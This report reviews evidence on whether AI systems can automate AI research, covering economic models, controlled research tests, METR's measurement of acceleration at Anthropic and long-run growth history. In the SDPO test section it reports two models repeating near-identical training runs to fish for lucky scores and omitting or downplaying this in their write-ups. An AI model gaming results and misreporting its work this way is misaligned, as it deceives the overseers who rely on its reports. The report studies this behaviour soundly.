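Tadepalli gives half the weight to the cost of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run. But the figure for running costs comes from the prices of a small set of open models over about a year and a half. According to the last row, if a company with fixed compute could achieve only gains that do not depend on scale, its efficiency returns would be about 0.1, too low for an explosion. That figure is for training, though, and the cost of running models may follow a different trend.

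The simulations probably understate the uncertainty about research effort, because they vary its growth rate only from 0.64 to 1.15. Leading companies also use ideas from outside, and research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by about 23% a year, or 0.21 on the same scale. Dividing efficiency's growth rate of 0.92 by 0.21 gives efficiency returns of more than 4. Counting compute for experiments as part of research effort raises its growth rate to 1.15 and lowers the returns to 0.8.

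Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for training or experiments. A shortage of either could prevent an explosion even in the 49% of draws that meet both conditions. The model also excludes full automation, because in it people always keep some share of the tasks. It represents an AI with better research judgment than any human as merely more efficient, which may underestimate what such an AI could achieve.

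### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Further analysis of the same historical data is unlikely to show how easily research labor can replace compute, because the two grew together. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure this elasticity of substitution directly. A trial could give similar research teams the same goal but very different amounts of compute, then compare the improvements they find. If teams with a tenth of the compute did nearly as well, skilled labor could probably replace many experiments. If their progress fell almost in proportion to their compute, compute would be a serious limit. The trial would also have to check whether the improvements still worked in much larger models.

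Epoch AI proposes removing innovations from AI systems one at a time to see how much each contributes as training runs grow, at larger scales than Gundlach and colleagues could afford. It also suggests measuring progress in the stages after the main training, where public data are scarce. Tests at the largest scale would cost as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run them.

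Companies could supply other evidence from their own records. Chan and colleagues ask how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, because better estimates of r depend on this. Tadepalli most wants to know how quickly leading models are coming to need less compute to run at a fixed level of performance, and whether more research speeds this up. If research staff grow at the rate in Tadepalli's central estimate, efficiency returns exceed 1 only if the compute needed falls by a factor of more than about 2.4 a year. Tadepalli's central estimate for this fall is a factor of 2.5 a year.

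## Controlled tests of AI systems doing research

A software intelligence explosion requires AI systems that can carry out research by themselves. To test this ability, evaluators give a system a defined research task and a fixed budget, then compare its result with a known standard, usually a result human researchers have achieved. By late 2026, AI systems had beaten people on several research tasks that a computer can score, but they had failed two demanding tests of complete research projects.

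### A training method that two models could not match

Epoch AI tested whether AI systems could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, and Epoch AI blocked their internet access. It gave each model 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips (GPUs) and a strong existing method to improve on.

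On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only gains within the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from Sol copying earlier methods it could see. Fable 5 reached 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When progress stalled, the models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model, and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's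 write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. A person therefore has to check every result, which reduces the labor that automation saves.

Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several failed experiments. No model matched the original score, including Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Most of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate than carrying them out, but here the models had trouble with both.

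SDPO was a hard standard to meet because it is a published success, and most attempts to invent a training method never become a paper. The test shows that these models could not produce a strong research result on demand. No human team tried the same task with the same budget, so the test doesn't show how the models compare with an average researcher, who might have failed too.

### Two unpublished research questions

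Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on research tasks with no score to maximize. The tasks were the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer each question and write a paper. It had $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for GPUs, and full web access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

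The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The highest mark on any criterion was 3 out of 4, for one paper's originality. The reviewers found that the agents chose data and experiments in an unprincipled way and drew conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

The agents went wrong mainly after coming up with their first ideas. They proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model credit unspent.

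Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems, and in dozens of rounds these reviews never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the team later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of running the better experiments they needed. Current systems are apparently better at recognizing bad research than at fixing it.

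GPT-5.6 Sol, running in its developer's own software, was given one of the same projects and failed in nearly all the same ways. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues thought the papers were too poor for this to have changed the verdict. A bigger limitation is that they could study only two papers, because careful grading takes an expert days. Some of the failures, such as exceeding the page limit and leaving money unspent, look easier to fix than poor judgment about when a question has been answered.

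### Tests that AI systems have passed

The best-known success is The AI Scientist, an automated pipeline described in *Nature* in 2026. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that the pipeline generates ideas, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews its own work. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major AI conference.

That workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and one of the team's three papers scored above the threshold. If each paper had only half the usual chance of acceptance, or 35%, and the three decisions were independent, at least one would still pass 73% of the time (1 − 0.65³). Peer review is also a noisy measure. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The AI Scientist showed in 2025 that a machine could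 complete every step of a small project, but not that the results were good.

Another system, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the ones that succeed, so an acceptance is weak evidence of how often a system does good work.

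The results are stronger where a computer can score the work:

- In a "speedrun" contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, Kirgis and colleagues report that agents from the company Prime Intellect beat its human baseline.
- In an experiment on training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a problem in AI safety research, a team of agents found better solutions than human researchers did with limited time.
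- Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI systems devise training methods and data to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the faults significantly, and the gains carried over to a benchmark that the systems had not optimized for.

METR (2026) now tests new models on a version of the speedrun with a restricted budget. METR relied largely on this speedrun when it rated Claude Mythos 5.2 highly on checkable tasks.

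Some tests have also measured research judgment. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps in a project are worth taking. A laboratory that can discard bad ideas early needs fewer experiments. But choosing between existing ideas is easier than producing a good one. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also abandoned sensible ideas after poor tests.

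A high score can also exaggerate how useful the work is. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that recent AI agents had written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests, but that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

### People misjudge how much AI helps them

Until AI systems can run research alone, they affect progress mainly through the people who use them. Those people's own estimates are the easiest measure of that effect, but they can be unreliable. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source programmers worked on tasks from their own projects, and it decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards the programmers estimated that AI had cut their working time by about 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

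METR (2026) no longer found a slowdown in a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, although both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because the people who gained most from AI avoided the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else in the meantime, which made it impossible to tell how long a single task had taken.

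For forecasts, this means that a researcher's report of working three times as fast may be wrong by a wide margin, and even an accurate report may measure the wrong thing. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about value to workers, their teams or their managers. Someone who uses AI to make a chart ten times as fast has gained a lot of speed but very little value if nobody needed the chart.

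In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant used AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. Participants were randomly assigned a model and tried to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives a trained model further training) run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, achieved in eight. This is a 1.8-fold speed-up between two models released within months of each other. The study did not measure the benefit of AI over no AI, and making a script faster is one of the easiest research tasks to check.

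### The argument from mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the failures on open-ended research matter less than they seem to. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he points out that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours in 2026. Understanding AI reported that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of another of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, a week after the essay appeared, and that he had found it with Claude.

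Patel expects AI research to follow the same path, because he thinks it suits these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they value a proof less if it teaches them nothing new. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if no one can explain why. Patel also thinks that many advances in AI come from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighboring fields. His example is the Transformer. Many researchers had identified its central mechanism, attention, before the 2017 paper, and an AI researcher he knows argues that someone could have invented the design two years earlier. Patel now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months.

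The best counterargument predates Patel's essay. In August, Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proving a statement is only part of mathematics, because someone must first find a statement worth proving. The possible statements that fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe, so a machine that could settle each one in a microsecond would still almost never come across an important one. Ord also measures this in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question adds only one bit, so if a theorem takes 100 bits to state, whoever asked the question supplied 99 of them.

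Ord found very little evidence about whether AI systems can ask good questions. There is no good benchmark for this skill, so developers have no clear reward to train it with. He accepts that AI may acquire it, perhaps very quickly. Some mathematicians already expect that. Litt (2026) assumes in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI will soon be reliably superhuman at most or all aspects of the subject.

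Patel quotes Ord and replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without this skill. That is a good reply about the goal of AI research, because someone has already asked how to make training cheaper. But the goal doesn't specify which of countless possible changes to try, so Ord's difficulty still applies to choosing among them.

Failed attempts also cost more in AI research than in mathematics, because testing an idea usually means training a model. In October, Retraction Watch reported that an OpenAI model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems, and Mowshowitz put the number it had attempted at about 4,000. A success rate of 9% is excellent when a computer can check proofs cheaply.

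Suppose one in 10,000 possible changes to a training method brings a large gain, and each test takes ten GPU-hours. Epoch AI's budget of 3,000 GPU-hours would then allow 300 tests, and a random search would have a 3% chance of success. A researcher whose guesses were a hundred times better than random would have a 95% chance. Good judgment about what to try can therefore save a lot of computing power, even when the goal is clear.

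Epoch AI's test is also direct evidence against a quick transfer from mathematics. The task had a fixed goal and a measurable result, which is what Patel thinks AI is good at, yet the models came nowhere near the human method. He could answer, perhaps rightly, that the tested models were not the latest and had small budgets, but his analogy would still be a prediction.

### Which parts of AI research are cheap to check

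AI research includes work at both extremes, and AI systems have done best where checking is fast and automatic.

| Part of the research | What a check requires | How AI systems have done |
|---|---|---|
| Making a program faster | Timing it and comparing its output | Well, and newer models help people much more |
| Training a small model more quickly | A short training run | Better than a human baseline |
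| Reducing a fault that benchmarks measure | Running the benchmarks, including one kept aside | Well on ten faults |
| Inventing a training method | Many GPU-hours, with repeated runs to rule out luck | 15% and 2% of a human method's gain |
| Finding out whether a gain survives at the largest scale | A training run that can take three months or more | Beyond the budgets of these tests |
| Answering an open-ended question | Days of an expert's time | Two rejections |
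| Choosing which question to study | Often years, until its consequences are clear | Very little evidence |

The upper rows cover much of the daily work at an AI company, so Patel's argument is a stronger reason to expect that work to speed up than to expect full automation, which requires AI to do the work in every row. Developers could narrow the gap by finding checks that need fewer resources, such as small experiments that reliably predict results at large scale.

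### What these tests leave out

A success in a controlled test is usually better evidence than a failure. If an AI system finds a faster training recipe and the recipe works when someone else runs it, the system can do that task. A failure shows only that one model did not succeed with one set of tools and one budget. Better tools or more attempts might have changed the result.

Each test also covers only a small part of AI research work. Epoch AI has divided the research work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one. Most tests use one or a few such tasks and a single agent or small group of agents. They provide little evidence about how thousands of AI systems would work together, or how AI systems would perform alongside people who correct their mistakes, which is how they are usually used today. According to the *Technical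 primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute, AI agents now write code and carry out experiments, while people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The projects are also short. Even six days, which is long for a test, is brief for a research project, and a system that stays on track for that long may still fail to do so over six months. Evaluators are planning larger tests. OpenRSI, a new benchmark project, lists tasks that would use up to about 20,000 GPU-hours per run, roughly seven times Epoch AI's compute budget for each model. Even these would be small compared with the largest training runs.

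These tests also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI can no longer use SDPO as an unseen standard for the newest models, because they seem to have been trained on the SDPO paper. Kirgis and colleagues' main agent used a model that Anthropic has since surpassed several times. Companies use their best systems internally before releasing them, and METR's conclusions about Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, almost seven weeks before its public release. METR learned much more from internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers what a company's researchers and unreleased models achieve together.

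## Measurements of faster progress inside AI companies

The most detailed study inside an AI company so far is METR's work at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which the team needed mostly for data analysis.

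METR published its assessment on November 5. Most of the team thought that Anthropic's models were probably gaining ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace plausible. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that not everyone on the team agreed with the majority view.

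Anthropic told METR how unreleased models had scored and when most of its employees could start using them. The dates matter because, long before the public hears of a model, it can help build its successor. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

### How the index measures a change of pace

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is of little use over several years, because good models eventually get nearly everything right. The index therefore estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using a curve of this form:

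expected score on a benchmark = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s controls how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be placed on one scale, as long as other models were tested on both benchmarks.

METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A reanalysis of METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) uses a recent trend of about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15 points a year.

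The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about the spread of task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The ratio depends on this assumption because ability has no natural unit. Nobody can check that a step from 130 to 140 points is as large as one from 150 to 160, and stretching the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster. A ratio of 1.1 would mean progress has barely sped up, so the index alone cannot establish that its speed has doubled.

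Including models from every developer lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make its own scores the better guide. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the change.

### What Anthropic removed

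Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR was able to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

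Outsiders therefore have enough information to debate the AECI trend, but not its cause. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but its reasons are among the redacted material. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. Even full access would not have settled the cause, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

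The 80% is a subjective estimate, and the speed-up it implies depends on how one divides the acceleration between AI and other causes. If the whole acceleration is twofold and AI accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used. A 60% share would give a factor of about 1.5. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

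METR's judgment deserves some weight partly because the result surprised its own staff, which makes them less likely to have read it into ambiguous data. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

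### What Anthropic reports about its own research

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The company said it wants the public and governments to be able to follow the pace of development. The figure that attracted the most attention was that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

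IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, chat messages and other documents into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

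Claude rated its own contribution, which is a weakness, especially since models in Epoch AI's research test overstated their own results. The percentage is also a poor measure of speed. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining tasks, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

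Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. These dates depend on the curve used. If February's figure is taken as 1%, a straight line reaches 90% in late 2027. If the odds that Claude leads a piece of work instead keep growing exponentially at the same rate, the share passes 90% in February 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the remaining work will be the hardest to hand over.

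Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Training real models did not become 52 times cheaper, presumably because engineers had already removed most of the waste from the code they actually use.

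### Code, output and pace

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. The company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) nevertheless calculated that AI coding agents alone had probably more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with the calculation, which assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be.

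Researchers' output is hard to define. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a demanding test, under which AI provides a 4x uplift if a company would be indifferent between keeping it and having technical staff who work four times as fast, at meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post describes it as very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level with Mythos Preview, even though its staff reported an average uplift of 4x in April. In October, employees in informal emoji polls put the uplift from the best internal model at about 12x. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

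The pace of progress rises much less than output does. Here is an example with invented but plausible weights:

1. Coding has a weight of one third in a researcher's output, so output rises with the cube root of the amount of code. Eight times the code doubles the output.
2. Researchers and compute for experiments have equal weight in software progress, and compute stays on its old trend. Doubling researchers' output then makes software progress √2, or 1.41, times as fast.
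3. Software supplies half of overall progress, and larger training runs supply the rest at their old rate. The overall pace becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.41, or 1.21 times what it was.

An eightfold rise in code has become a 21% rise in the pace of progress. Using the same weights for larger uplifts gives:

| Uplift to researchers' output | Speed of software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
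| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, inferring output from the pace of progress. If overall progress has doubled because of software, software progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up. Squaring this gives an uplift of 4 to 9. Several months of faster progress have also used up some of the easier ideas, so the uplift today may need to be about 10. Cotra finds this matches the staff polls surprisingly well.

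The match is less impressive than it looks. The open-source programmers in METR's trial thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down, so people's estimates of their own speed are a poor check. The squaring also depends on the equal weights. If compute for experiments had a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, tripling the speed of software progress would take an uplift of 27. Hardly anyone at Anthropic seems to claim that much. Either experiments matter less than spending on them suggests, or AI has contributed less to the doubling than METR guesses.

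### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also discusses its research speed in regular risk reports, and METR has reviewed two of them. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR found the evidence inadequate because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because later evidence indicated that the model could not automate research in the important fields.

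More broadly, METR criticized the argument for overlooking the chance that AI could greatly speed up progress before it automates research completely. A company that asks only whether AI can replace its researchers will answer "no" as long as a few tasks still need people, even if progress has become several times faster. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the report relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

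By August, Anthropic was saying in a public report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was a factor just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

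The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The difference mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic will have reached "dramatically accelerated progress" when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic has already met it.

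### Other explanations for the steeper curve

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index had already accelerated once without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90% acceleration in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, methods that people invented. A near-doubling in the index's slope is therefore not by itself a sign that AI is improving AI, and the latest one could partly reflect another human invention. Because of the earlier acceleration, METR was also comparing recent progress with an already fast period, which makes a further doubling more remarkable.

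A larger model could have produced a one-time jump. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of Anthropic models larger than Opus. If Anthropic trained it with more compute than its usual trend would predict, progress might slow again with later models. The post estimates that training took about 10^27 operations, which is roughly on the industry's long-term trend but might be above Anthropic's own.

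Unreleased models make it less plausible that progress jumped once at Mythos with no lasting change in speed. Public models alone could plausibly fit that pattern, but the internal models kept improving quickly afterwards, and including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9, as Mowshowitz notes. However, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. In that case, progress did accelerate, but by less than METR's central estimate.

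The size of the estimated acceleration also depends on the start date the analyst chooses. After Mythos Preview, estimates of the change in slope ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 across different start dates. An analyst who picks the date after seeing the scores can easily make a lucky run of models look like a new trend. At that time, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers, which fits METR's view that AI became the main cause only later.

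Tuning to benchmarks is another possible explanation. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the concern that Anthropic optimizes more for its internal benchmarks than for Epoch AI's independent tests, and cites the technology writer Ramez Naam, who rescaled the company's scores. Inflated scores would create a false acceleration only if the tuning had become heavier after October 2025, because raising every score by five points, or by 10%, would leave the ratio between the old and new slopes unchanged. Heavier tuning is possible, since companies have more reason to chase scores when competition intensifies. Outsiders could test for it by comparing AECI with results on problems that no developer had seen.

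Records of actual discoveries are a measure of progress that is harder to game. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, published in August 2026 by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, examines public time series of discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms. Finding a security flaw or proving a theorem is useful in itself, so these series avoid some of the problems of benchmarks. However, they measure AI research only indirectly. A surge of new theorems would show that AI had become good at mathematics, but not that it was helping to build better AI. Companies also keep their best training methods secret, so the public record of algorithms could look flat while progress inside a company doubled. The study also came out before OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October.

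Together, the sceptical explanations (a slow baseline, a jump from a larger model and somewhat heavier tuning) could make a modest speed-up look like a doubling. They explain the AECI curve, but not why evaluators who saw much more evidence still estimated a speed-up of about two times. For someone who cannot see that evidence, around 1.5 times seems a reasonable estimate, with a wide margin on both sides, and there has probably been some real acceleration.

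### Why a doubled pace can fade

If AI gave researchers a fixed uplift and then stopped improving as a researcher, progress would speed up and then slow down again. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas faster. Suppose research effort has to double every year to keep software progress steady, and hiring and new chips provide exactly that. AI then triples the total effort. In the standard model, with no further contribution from AI, the pace of software progress changes as follows:

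| Years after AI triples research effort | Software progress compared with the old pace |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.1 |

To stay at three times the old pace, effort would have to grow eightfold a year, because three years' worth of added difficulty would arrive in one. Hiring and new chips double effort each year, so AI would have to multiply it by another four every year. Cotra also argues, without these numbers, that the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, and that progress accelerates further only if the uplift grows even faster.

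A doubled pace that lasts would therefore be evidence that AI's contribution is still rising, but not that the process could sustain itself. Anthropic's models become better researchers partly because the company trains them with more compute each year. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays fixed, and acceleration continues only if r is above 1. METR's estimate comes from a company whose compute was growing throughout, so it cannot show what would happen if that growth stopped.

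Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, and calls this a naive extrapolation. A single measured change in slope provides little support for compounding, and a second would be better evidence. If Anthropic's pace rose from double its old level to triple by late 2027, while training compute grew no faster than before, feedback from AI would be the natural explanation. If the pace fell back towards 1.3 times the old level, the acceleration of 2026 would look more like the one in 2024.

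### Whether a bottleneck is in sight

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. This may be the assessment's most important finding about a possible intelligence explosion, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so readers cannot tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how much faster research would have to become before one of them mattered.

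One researcher told METR in an interview that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone. With AI, they now try far more ideas. Running more experiments takes more compute, which is the constraint AI researchers mention most often. A company can reach that limit gradually, dropping the least promising experiments first, so the limit might not be obvious in advance.

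People may also limit progress, since the speed-up in METR's assessment comes mainly from AI that helps researchers. Globaia, a website that summarizes the findings, reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

The doubling provides a rough test of the ceilings that economists have proposed for research with limited compute. If AI labor has tripled the speed of software progress, as the equal-weights example requires, then a ceiling of twice the old pace is too low. A ceiling of about six times the old pace, which follows from the elasticity that critics took from American manufacturing, is still possible. With that ceiling, software progress could double in speed only once more, and overall progress would reach about 3.5 times its old pace before more compute became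 essential.

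## From advanced AI to rapid economic growth: history and models

AI research could speed up severalfold while the rest of the economy grew at its usual pace, because most people work in other fields. Economists who expect the whole economy to speed up cite past accelerations in growth and models in which machines can replace workers.

### Growth over the very long run

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer studied growth over the past million years. According to Ord's summary, growth sped up enormously, and its rate was roughly proportional to the number of people alive. One explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology feeds more people. When the growth rate is proportional to population, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The 1960 forecast of an infinite population by 2026 came from much the same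 curve.

Robin Hanson describes the same history as long periods of steady growth with abrupt jumps between them. By his rough estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after they industrialized. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two jumps are too few to predict whether there will be a third or how large it would be.

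The last century or so fits neither pattern of acceleration. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars, airplanes and computers all arrived in that time, and none of them raised the growth rate. Sceptics infer that AI probably won't raise it either.

People who expect faster growth interpret the same century differently. They argue that growth stopped accelerating because birth rates in richer countries fell around 1900, so more output no longer led to more people. Electricity and computers could not restore this feedback loop because they still needed people to work with them. AI that replaces workers could, because more output would again lead to more workers, in the form of AI systems.

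Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use the history of economic growth to estimate the chance that a new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared in that time. A simple statistical rule then puts the chance at 40%. They think the true chance is considerably lower, and an estimate based on one event is weak evidence either way.

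The early data are also very weak, because nobody counted people in prehistory, and estimates of output combine guesses about population and living standards. If between 2 and 10 million people were alive 10,000 years ago, and 200 million were alive 8,000 years later, average growth was between 0.04% and 0.06% a year, far below any modern rate. But we can't tell from a single average over 8,000 years whether growth rose gradually, as Kremer's account requires, or stayed flat after farming began, as in Hanson's. The record is good evidence that growth can become more than ten times faster, but poor evidence for any particular equation used to project future growth.

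### Labor that investment can increase

In most growth models, labor is the one major input that investment can't increase. A country can spend this year's output on more machines, but not on more adults who can work next year. If AI systems could do people's jobs, investment could increase labor as well as machinery. More AI workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more AI workers.

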